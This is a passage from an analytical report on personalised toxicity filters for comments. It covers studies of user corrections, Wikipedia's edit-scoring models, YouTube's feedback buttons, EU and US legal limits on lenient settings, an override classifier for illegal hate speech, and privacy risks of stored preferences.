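All 16 participants nevertheless preferred steering to automatic revision, even though they found it mentally demanding. They liked choosing which mistakes to fix. One cared more about catching racism and xenophobia than comments that were merely mean. Accuracy and F1 don't reflect this priority because they count every missed comment equally. Another participant changed their mind about some labels while revising the filter. Participants had labelled the test comments beforehand, so a filter that matched their new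 views could score lower.

Steering may therefore have helped in ways that the scores don't capture. Participants rated the filters they had steered as more accurate, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a few memorable examples, or the effort participants had put in, could have produced that impression.

### Why a feeling of improvement is weak evidence

People can think a classifier has improved when it has not changed. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) asked 144 crowd workers to review a program that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science. The program was right 80% of the time in each of three rounds of 15 passages.

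One group of participants only reviewed the program's results, a second corrected its answers, and a third also chose which words should have counted most. The team told the second and third groups that the program would learn from their feedback, and made them wait 45 seconds between rounds while it supposedly did so, but it learned nothing. Participants' estimates of its accuracy still rose with each round, and the type of feedback made no significant difference.

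Easier passages at the end could have explained this rise, so the team repeated the experiment with 94 students and varied the order of the passages. Estimates rose again between the first and last rounds. People who gave no feedback showed the same pattern, so participants may simply have got used to how the program worked.

By contrast, 107 people who checked whether a program had found the faces in photographs thought it was getting worse, although its accuracy was also fixed at 80%. In the team's earlier study, *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020), 153 people judged a similar program. Those who corrected it gave lower estimates of its accuracy than those who did not, even when its real accuracy rose from 70% to 90%.

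Honeycutt and colleagues suspect that the difference depends on how debatable the feedback is. A missed face is plainly an error, whereas people can disagree about which words best identify a history book. Toxicity is also debatable, so users of a comment filter may tend to see improvement where there is none, but these experiments didn't test that. A service could avoid the problem by showing users decisions from the old and new filters without revealing which is which.

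### Three weeks with ten YouTube creators

Puffin is a version of Promptimizer for managing YouTube comments. Wang and colleagues had ten creators use it for three weeks. The creators' channels ranged from fewer than 500 subscribers to more than a million, and each creator spent about three hours in total on the study.

The creators built 41 filters. Eighteen were for finding welcome comments, such as video ideas or questions that deserved an answer. The other 23 were for moderation, and about half of those dealt with abuse, including three for hate speech and two for personal attacks. The rest covered things like spam, scams and gossip about the creator's relationships.

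The ten creators had to revise their filters at least three times a week, so they must have made at least 90 revisions in total. The paper doesn't report the number of revisions or how many individual mistakes the creators marked. Because the revisions were required, the trial can't show how often creators would correct a filter unprompted.

The trial did not measure accuracy either. Creators said that their filters worked well and improved with refinement, but the trial had no separate set of labelled comments and no comparison group. Puffin displays a count of right and wrong decisions among the comments a creator has checked, but this is not a fair test because the software uses the same comments to choose new prompts. The creators' regular task was to review comments their filters had caught, which is again one-sided feedback because it shows false positives but not what the filters missed.

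No correction could fix some mistakes. One creator wanted to remove comments unrelated to the video, but the filter had no information about the video. Another creator's filter for personal attacks reacted to two commenters insulting each other because it could not distinguish those insults from ones aimed at her.

Six of the ten creators kept using Puffin or were interested in doing so. Most of the others received too few comments to need it. This is encouraging for a research prototype, but the participants were probably keener than most creators, since the team emailed more than 200 creators and enrolled only five that way. Participants also didn't pay for the language model, which cost an estimated $20 to $30 per person per week.

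One creator thought that refining his filters helped keep them effective as his audience's comments changed. The three-week study was too short to test this. Puffin also ran on a version of GPT-4 from November 2023, and a current model might filter more accurately from the first description, leaving fewer errors to correct.

### Wikipedia's editors and a shared model

Wikipedia offers the best-documented cases of users correcting a shared classifier, although its models judge article edits, not abusive comments. *ORES* (Halfaker and Geiger, 2019) describes a service that scores edits by how likely they are to damage an article. Volunteers who patrol for vandalism use the scores to decide which edits to check first.

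When the service reached Italian Wikipedia, a volunteer set up a page where patrollers could list its mistakes. Within hours, they noticed that many false positives involved the word "ha". The developers had put "ha" on a list of informal words because in most languages it is probably a joke when it appears in an encyclopedia article, but in Italian it means "has". They took "ha" off the Italian list, left "hahaha" on it, and deployed a new model.

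A few people's corrections changed the scores for everyone who patrolled Italian Wikipedia. Halfaker and Geiger report that the new model "showed clear improvements" but give no figures. The improvement is easy to believe because the error had such a specific cause. But people found a pattern in the errors and developers fixed it, so the case doesn't show what would happen if a service trained directly on thousands of unexplained reports.

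After a year of using a model that rated article quality, editors on Basque Wikipedia felt that it gave too much credit for category links. The developers removed that feature and retrained the model. Its measured performance fell slightly, but editors reported that the new ratings matched their own idea of quality better. They may have noticed something the test labels didn't capture, or they may have liked the model more because the developers had followed their advice. A blind comparison could have distinguished between these explanations.

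### Moderators' decisions as training labels

A service could also learn from its moderators' routine decisions instead of asking users for corrections. Wikipedia's editors often revert (undo) each other's edits. In *Fair multilingual vandalism detection system for Wikipedia*, Trokhymovych, Aslam and colleagues (2023) used six months of these decisions in 47 languages to train a model that predicts whether an edit will be reverted. On edits from the following week, it outperformed ORES, an older system for scoring Wikipedia edits.

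*Wikibench* (2024) reports the opposite ranking for Revert-Risk, another model that learned from reverts. Wikipedia editors labelled edits as damaging or not and discussed the difficult cases. The researchers then calculated each model's AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen damaging edit above a randomly chosen harmless one. ORES, which had learned from editors' explicit labels, had an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.79 for Revert-Risk.

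The results can both be right because they measure different things. A revert shows that an editor undid an edit, but editors do that for many reasons. In one case from *Wikibench*, someone removed vandalism and the vandal kept putting it back. Revert-Risk correctly predicted that the good edit would be reverted, but that prediction would mislead a patroller looking for damage. Trokhymovych and colleagues filtered out many such edit wars before training, but reverts can still happen for other reasons.

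A toxicity classifier trained on moderators' removals may get better at predicting removals without getting better at recognising abuse. If the test also uses removals as the correct answers, it can't detect the difference. Neither Wikipedia study compares the same model before and after training on new decisions, so they are more useful for designing tests of retraining than for estimating how much it helps.

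Labels that people attach to their own posts can be even less suitable. *Toxicity in the Decentralized Web and the Potential for Model Sharing* (2022) trained classifiers on the content warnings that people had added to posts on independently run social media servers. On most servers, the average of the F1 scores for posts with and without warnings was 0.6 or less. The warnings agreed with Perspective's toxicity labels hardly more often than chance, with a kappa of 0.01. The researchers attribute this to differences in what people consider sensitive. Content warnings aren't corrections, but a platform that trains on user reports could have the same problem if people use the same report button to mean different things.

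### What companies have announced

Wikipedia's developers have considered using moderators' corrections to retrain the model behind Automoderator, a tool that automatically reverts edits the model scores above a threshold. In June 2023, Wikimedia Phabricator's *Retrain revert risk models on a regular basis* proposed letting moderators report Automoderator's false positives, with extra weight for administrators' reports. The proposal expressed confidence that retraining, perhaps every week, could make the model substantially better. The machine learning team replied that it was still very far from being able to automate training. The page reports no results from such retraining.

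A later notice on Wikimedia Phabricator offered communities a second model for Automoderator, which the developers believed would revert more edits with a lower false positive rate. The notice includes no measurements and doesn't attribute the expected improvement to moderators' reports.

In announcements about their toxicity classifiers, YouTube and Google both said that corrections could improve the classifiers, but neither company seems to have published scores from before and after corrections.

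### Mozilla's test of YouTube's buttons

A large controlled test of user feedback does exist for YouTube's personalised video recommendations. Mozilla's *Does this button work?* (September 2022) used data from 22,722 volunteers, who shared it through a browser extension that also let them reject videos. A randomised experiment compared YouTube's feedback options with a control group. To check whether YouTube went on to recommend similar videos, research assistants judged pairs of rejected and later recommended videos, with help from a model that measured similarity.

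| Feedback | Pairs judged similar | Reduction compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Control group | 39% | |
| "Not interested" | 35% | 11% |
| "Dislike" | 35% | 12% |
| "Remove from watch history" | 28% | 29% |
| "Don't recommend channel" | 22% | 43% |

The middle column comes from Tubefilter (2022), which describes the 39% as a share of participants. In Mozilla's own chart, it is a share of video pairs, and only those Mozilla considered high-risk, so the figure doesn't mean that 39% of all recommendations were unwanted.

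YouTube's "Dislike" and "Not interested" buttons are the closest equivalents to telling a filter that one decision was wrong, and they had little effect. The most effective button blocks a whole channel, which is more like adding to an exception list than retraining a classifier. Some of its effect probably came from removing that channel's videos, without YouTube learning anything about the viewer's taste.

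According to Gizmodo, YouTube objected that its controls are not meant to filter out whole topics or viewpoints, because that could create echo chambers. If so, the weak effect of "Dislike" was partly a design choice. A toxicity filter could generalise more from each correction, but it might then hide comments the user never objected to.

Mozilla also published one participant's history over several months. In December 2021, this person removed from their watch history a video about a grandmother who ate cookie dough. Similar medical stories appeared within a week and were still appearing three months later. Several other participants complained that unwanted videos eventually came back. These accounts can't show how quickly the effect of feedback fades, and the published percentages don't compare the first weeks after a rejection with later ones.

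## Legal and social limits on personal settings

A filter that learns a reader doesn't mind hate speech will show that reader hate speech, some of which may be illegal. A service can prevent this with a fixed limit, a rule that no personal setting can switch off. Although readers are filtering their own view, their settings can also affect the people under attack and other readers.

### Personal models and explicit hate

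In *Personalization up to a Point*, Moscato, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how much explicit hate personal models let through. They used ratings from the 17,280-person survey to train a model with a separate output layer for each of 2,883 raters. For comparison, they trained an ordinary model on majority labels.

They ran both models on the test suite from *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020). It contains 2,563 plainly hateful sentences, such as a threat to shoot the next Muslim the writer sees, and 1,165 similar sentences that are not hateful.

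| | Majority model | Personal model, all raters | Personal model, 155 most lenient raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macro F1 on raters' own labels | 0.690 | 0.746 | 0.673 |
| Recall on HateCheck | 0.941 | 0.842 | 0.418 |

The lenient raters are those who saw nothing toxic in more than half of the comments they rated, where most raters did. The personal model matched their labels better than the majority model, which had a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for toxic and harmless comments) of 0.544 on those labels. But for 62% of the lenient raters, the personal model labelled all their test comments harmless, which in effect switched off their filter.

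Overall recall fell from 0.941 to 0.842. About three quarters of that drop would have happened without the lenient raters, since recall for everyone else was 0.866.

The majority model's high recall is also less impressive than it looks, because its scores imply that it flagged about 72% of the sentences that were not hateful. By the same calculation, the personal model flagged roughly 57% of them. Its lower recall is therefore partly a trade-off for fewer false alarms.

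The 0.418 may partly reflect a lack of data. Moscato and colleagues required at least 35 training labels from each rater but made an exception for lenient raters. The number of output layers implies that all but two of the 155 had fewer than 35 labels.

Still, some of the personal model's mistakes are worrying. The majority model mostly missed hate with unusual spelling or indirect wording. The personal model also missed threats that the majority model caught.

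### Overriding the personal model

Moscato and colleagues' remedy is a second classifier that can overrule the first:

1. The personal model decides whether to hide a comment from this user. If it does, the comment stays hidden.
2. If the personal model would show the comment, a language model compares it with a written definition of illegal hate speech. It answers yes or no and states its confidence from 0 to 100.
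3. If the answer is yes and the confidence reaches a set level, the service hides the comment. Otherwise, the personal model's decision stands.

Suppose a lenient user's model would show the threat against Muslims, and the second classifier outputs "yes" with a confidence of 97. The service hides the threat if the required confidence is 95 but shows it if the required confidence is 98. The second classifier can't restore a comment that the personal model has hidden.

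The table shows how many raters had at least one decision overridden, and whether their macro F1 rose or fell.

| Required confidence | Survey comments: affected | Gained | Lost | HateCheck: affected | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 88.6% | 88.6% |
| 95 | 6.0% | 3.3% | 2.7% | 91.4% | 91.3% |
| 90 | 8.3% | 4.4% | 3.9% | 91.5% | 91.4% |
| 85 | 33.0% | 17.3% | 15.6% | 91.5% | 91.4% |

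A rater gained if the filter matched their own labels on the survey comments better than before. Raters who gained and raters who lost nearly balanced out, and the average score changed by less than 1%. At a level of 85, the median gain was 0.10 and the median loss was 0.07, but each rater had only about 12 test comments, so a single changed decision can move the score by about 0.08.

On HateCheck, a gain means only that decisions came closer to the test suite's labels, regardless of what the rater would have wanted. For lenient raters, macro F1 rose by more than 30 percentage points between levels 100 and 95. Moscato and colleagues acknowledge that an improvement was to be expected, because the second classifier alone caught 99.6% of the suite's hateful sentences.

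A service would need to choose the level carefully. Lowering it from 90 to 85 quadrupled the share of raters affected on ordinary survey comments, and nearly half of those affected got a filter that fitted them worse.

### How well the test represents users and the law

Moscato and colleagues treated raters as users and any rating of "slightly toxic" or higher as a wish to hide the comment. But the survey's participants rejected only a minority of such comments. The F1 scores therefore measure how well the models predict toxicity ratings, which are a poor guide to what people want hidden. The results also come from a single training run.

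The test suite only approximates the law. *Council Framework Decision 2008/913/JHA* (2008) requires EU member states to punish people who publicly incite violence or hatred against groups defined by race, colour, religion, descent, or national or ethnic origin. Of the seven groups in HateCheck, only black people, Muslims and immigrants clearly fit this list. Some national laws protect the other four: women, trans people, gay people and disabled people. Moscato and colleagues included these groups in the second classifier's prompt.

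HateCheck also counts "I hate" followed by the name of a group as hateful, although the sentence may not incite anyone. Member states can choose to punish only conduct that is threatening, abusive or insulting, or likely to disturb public order. But the suite labels "I will hurt you" as not hateful because the sentence mentions no group, although such a threat may be illegal for other reasons. A miss on HateCheck is therefore not the same as a breach of the law.

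Labels from lawyers would make a better test. *A Legal Approach to Hate Speech* (2020) used the EU definition to label posts. The researchers first gave German prosecutors 156 invented posts, because prosecutors would have had to investigate real ones. The prosecutors largely agreed on which posts were punishable, while lay people who judged posts without detailed guidance agreed very little. *Hate Speech According to the Law* (2024) found that experts' agreement also depends on which country's law they apply. A service with users in several countries may therefore need several limits.

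A fixed limit should raise few false alarms, because the user can't undo them. Perspective would have been a poor choice because, in Röttger and colleagues' tests, it wrongly flagged 84% of sentences that quoted hate in order to condemn it and 72% of those that used reclaimed slurs. Moscato and colleagues' prompt exempts both uses. The second classifier's scores imply that it still flagged about 16% of HateCheck's non-hateful sentences, although it should make mistakes less often on ordinary comments than on sentences written to be difficult.

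### What EU law requires of platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act defines illegal content as anything that breaks EU law or a national law compatible with it. A platform is not liable for an illegal post that it doesn't know about. Once it knows, it can lose that protection unless it quickly removes the post or disables access to it.

Anyone can report a post. The platform is then treated as knowing about the illegal content if a diligent platform could recognise the post as illegal without a detailed legal examination. National authorities can also order platforms to take action, but the Act rules out any general duty to monitor what people post.

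Hiding an illegal post from one reader would not satisfy this law, since everyone else could still see it. But a lenient filter doesn't break the law merely by showing a post that the platform doesn't know is illegal. The "legal violations" in Moscato and colleagues' work are classification errors, which may or may not lead to a breach.

Their remedy could create a new problem for the platform. If the second classifier labels a comment illegal with a confidence of 97, and the platform hides it from one user but not from others, the platform may find it hard to claim that it did not know the comment was illegal. A safer design would send the comment to a human reviewer, who could remove it for everyone. Under the Act, platforms do not lose their protection just because they look for illegal posts voluntarily and in good faith.

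A platform that makes a post less visible because it considers the post illegal or against its terms must normally tell the author why. This duty doesn't seem to apply when a reader's own setting hides the post, because the platform has made no such judgement. It probably does apply to an override based on a legal definition.

Each year, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess risks such as the spread of illegal content and take reasonable steps to reduce them. The European Commission enforces these duties, while national authorities supervise smaller platforms (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026). Reddit joined the list of very large platforms in August 2026. Fines can reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), which concerns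 scam advertisements.

Even specialists and platforms often disagree about individual posts. Under a voluntary EU code, platforms promise to review at least half the notices from expert monitors within 24 hours. The European Commission's *First results published under the revised Code of Conduct* (2026) reports that the platforms tested in late 2025 kept this promise. But all except X disputed a significant share of the cases or classed them as errors. Many errors seem to have happened because monitors used the wrong reporting channel.

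### How US law differs

The Freedom Forum's *What Is Section 230 and Why Should I Care?* explains that the US First Amendment protects even distasteful speech from government interference, and that platforms decide for themselves whether to allow it. Some speech, such as a genuine threat of violence, is not protected. But for most hate speech, the platform chooses the limit that users cannot change.

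Section 230, a US federal law, is unusually favourable to personal filters. It prevents courts from treating a platform as the publisher of its users' posts. The text in Justia's *2017 US Code* (2017) also makes it national policy to encourage technologies that "maximize user control over what information is received". Another part, which Senator Warner's office reproduces, protects platforms and users who restrict objectionable material in good faith, even if the Constitution protects that material. This part also protects companies that give others the technical means to restrict it.

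The Congressional Research Service's *Social Media* reports that courts have blocked some state social media laws on First Amendment grounds. The case law was still developing when *First Amendment Challenges to Regulation of Social Media* (Benson and Brannon, 2026) reviewed it for Congress in August 2026. A service can apply different limits in different countries, as Bluesky does with its country-specific labellers.

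### Abuse that its target no longer sees

A journalist might find one comment under her article that calls her pathetic, another that gives her home address, and a third that mentions the train she takes home. A personal filter deals well with the insult, since she no longer has to read it, but hiding the address from her does not stop other people from seeing and using it. Hiding the third comment could put her in danger, because it may be a threat that she needs to know about.

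Removing a post for everyone can help its target. Marginal Revolution's *The economics of Twitter moderation* (2022) quotes the abstract of a field experiment in which the economist Rafael Jiménez Durán reported randomly chosen hateful posts to Twitter. Reporting made the posts more likely to be removed and the people they attacked more active. It did not change how active the posters were or how likely they were to post hate again. But the experiment did not compare removing posts with hiding them only from their targets, so it can't show how much a personal filter would have achieved.

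A service can reduce the danger of hidden threats by running a separate threat classifier on the comments a user's filter hides. Suppose the journalist's filter hides 200 comments a week, including 2 real threats. If the classifier catches 90% of threats and wrongly flags 3% of the other comments, it will flag about 8 comments a week, nearly 2 of them threats. A friend or moderator can read those 8 for her. The classifier would still miss one threat in ten, so the service should also keep the hidden comments as possible evidence.

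EU countries must be able to prosecute the most serious cases of illegal hate speech without waiting for the victim to report them. But somebody has to notice the comment, and personal filters can make that less likely. Suppose 200 of a comment's 1,000 readers would find it abusive, and 3% of those who see it would report it. Without filters, the platform would get about 6 reports. If personal filters hide the comment from 150 of the 200, it can expect only 1 or 2. A platform that reviews comments after five reports might never review this one.

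The platform could also count how many people's filters hide each comment and use the counts to decide which comments to review first. A moderator should still decide whether to remove a comment. Otherwise, one group's strict settings would determine what everyone else can read.

Another objection is that personal filters make the victims of abuse do the work of avoiding it. Jhaver and colleagues' interviewees wanted platforms and lawmakers to share this burden. Good defaults and ready-made filters reduce the effort, and a fixed limit requires none from users. Easier reporting also helps. On 30 November 2026, the European Commission made binding Meta's commitments to simplify the reporting of illegal content on Facebook and Instagram (*Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). Meta has four months to carry them out.

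### Whether audiences would separate

If readers choose very different filters, they will see different conversations under the same article. People who dislike abuse will no longer see it or object to it, so the people who post it may be left with an audience that tolerates or enjoys it. Readers may also see replies without the comment that provoked them.

No one seems to have simulated this for personal toxicity filters. The closest simulations study recommendation and use language models as the users. In *Agent-Based Modelling Meets Generative AI in Social Network Simulations* (2024), simulated users reshared far more posts when the system matched posts to their preferences than when it chose them at random, and they formed groups that had fewer links to each other. *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (2026) describes an earlier simulation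 in which showing users other people with similar views could increase polarisation.

These results are weak evidence about toxicity filters. A recommendation system chooses nearly everything a person sees, while a toxicity filter usually removes a small share of it. Simulated users may also react differently from real people. The risk is probably greater for filters that mistake disagreement for abuse, because they would remove opposing views along with insults.

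### Experiments that hid toxic posts

A field experiment provides better evidence of what happens when toxic posts are hidden. For *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (2025), Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues recruited 742 people to install a browser extension for Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. After two weeks of observation, the extension began filtering what a randomly chosen group saw, without telling them. For six weeks, it hid every post and comment that scored above 0.3 on the Detoxify classifier, about 7% of what the group would have seen.

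| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| Average toxicity of text shown | −73% |
| Time on Facebook | −1.3 minutes a day (−9%) |
| Advertisements shown on Facebook | −27% |
| Advertisements shown on Twitter | −6% |
| Time on other, unfiltered sites | +1.8 minutes a day (+22%) |
| Toxicity of users' own Facebook posts and comments | −30% |
| Toxicity of users' own Twitter posts and comments | −25% |

Users with the filter wrote less toxic content themselves, which suggests that a personal filter can also benefit people who don't use one, because they have less abuse to read. The filter also left the mix of topics in people's feeds mostly unchanged, which is some reassurance that personal filters won't split users into separate audiences. But everyone in the treated group had the same threshold, so the experiment could not show what happens when people choose different ones.

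The users did not choose to have a filter. Someone who asks for one may be happier with it and less likely to move to other sites. The extension worked only in desktop browsers, although the researchers found no sign that people posted more from Twitter's mobile app instead.

The results give platforms a financial reason not to promote strong filters. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues estimated that Facebook and Twitter lost about $440 in advertising revenue from the study's participants. A similar percentage loss across a whole platform would be large.

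People who use a platform less may not be worse off. In a separate experiment with 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments. There was some evidence that people wanted more money to read a hateful post than a similar neutral one. There was no clear difference for profanity, and participants found the profane post more entertaining than a milder version. This is another reason to let users set separate limits for swearing and hate.

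An average can also hide differences between users. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) reports an experiment that replaced a personalised feed with random posts. People who had previously seen the most toxic material saw less of it, while those who had seen the least saw more. The number of posts viewed changed most in the first group.

Reordering posts may harm platforms less than hiding them. Northwestern University (2026) reports that giving less prominence to toxic posts and very frequent posters reduced exposure to toxicity without making the platform less enjoyable. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and Beknazar-Yuzbashev, 2026) reports that new ranking methods tested on Facebook, X and Reddit reduced polarisation without a loss of engagement. Neither experiment tested filters that users set themselves, and enjoyment and engagement are different measures.

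### What a record of someone's dislikes reveals

A personal filter needs a record of its user's preferences, and that record can be sensitive. Hiding comments about miscarriage, eating disorders or a particular religion may reveal something about the user's health or beliefs. An attacker who obtained the record would also know what to write to hurt the user.

A lenient setting can also reveal information about a user. Moscato and colleagues were able to identify the 155 most lenient raters from the labels those raters gave. A platform could do the same with its users, then sell advertising aimed at those who tolerate hate speech, or pass their names to the authorities. But a lenient setting doesn't prove that someone shares the views they read, since researchers, journalists and moderators may need to see hateful posts.

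The designs differ in how much they reveal about a person. A threshold is a single number that shows little more than how strict the person is. Anyone who obtains a list of labelled comments or a written prompt can read it. An output layer can also be revealing, even though it is only a set of numbers. In Moscato and colleagues' model, the parameter counts imply that each person's layer consisted of 1,538 numbers. Anyone with the whole model could run comments about abortion or immigration through that layer and see which ones it would hide.

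The Digital Services Act leaves EU data protection law in force, and very large platforms must include the protection of personal data in their risk assessments. No one seems to have measured how much an outsider could learn from a personal toxicity filter.

Storing the record on the user's own device would limit who can see it, but a filter that uses a remote language model would still have to send that model the prompt and any examples. A service could delete the labels after training, but if the user then wanted to take back a label, the service could not retrain the model without it. Users should at least be able to see the record, delete it, and keep it from being used for advertising.
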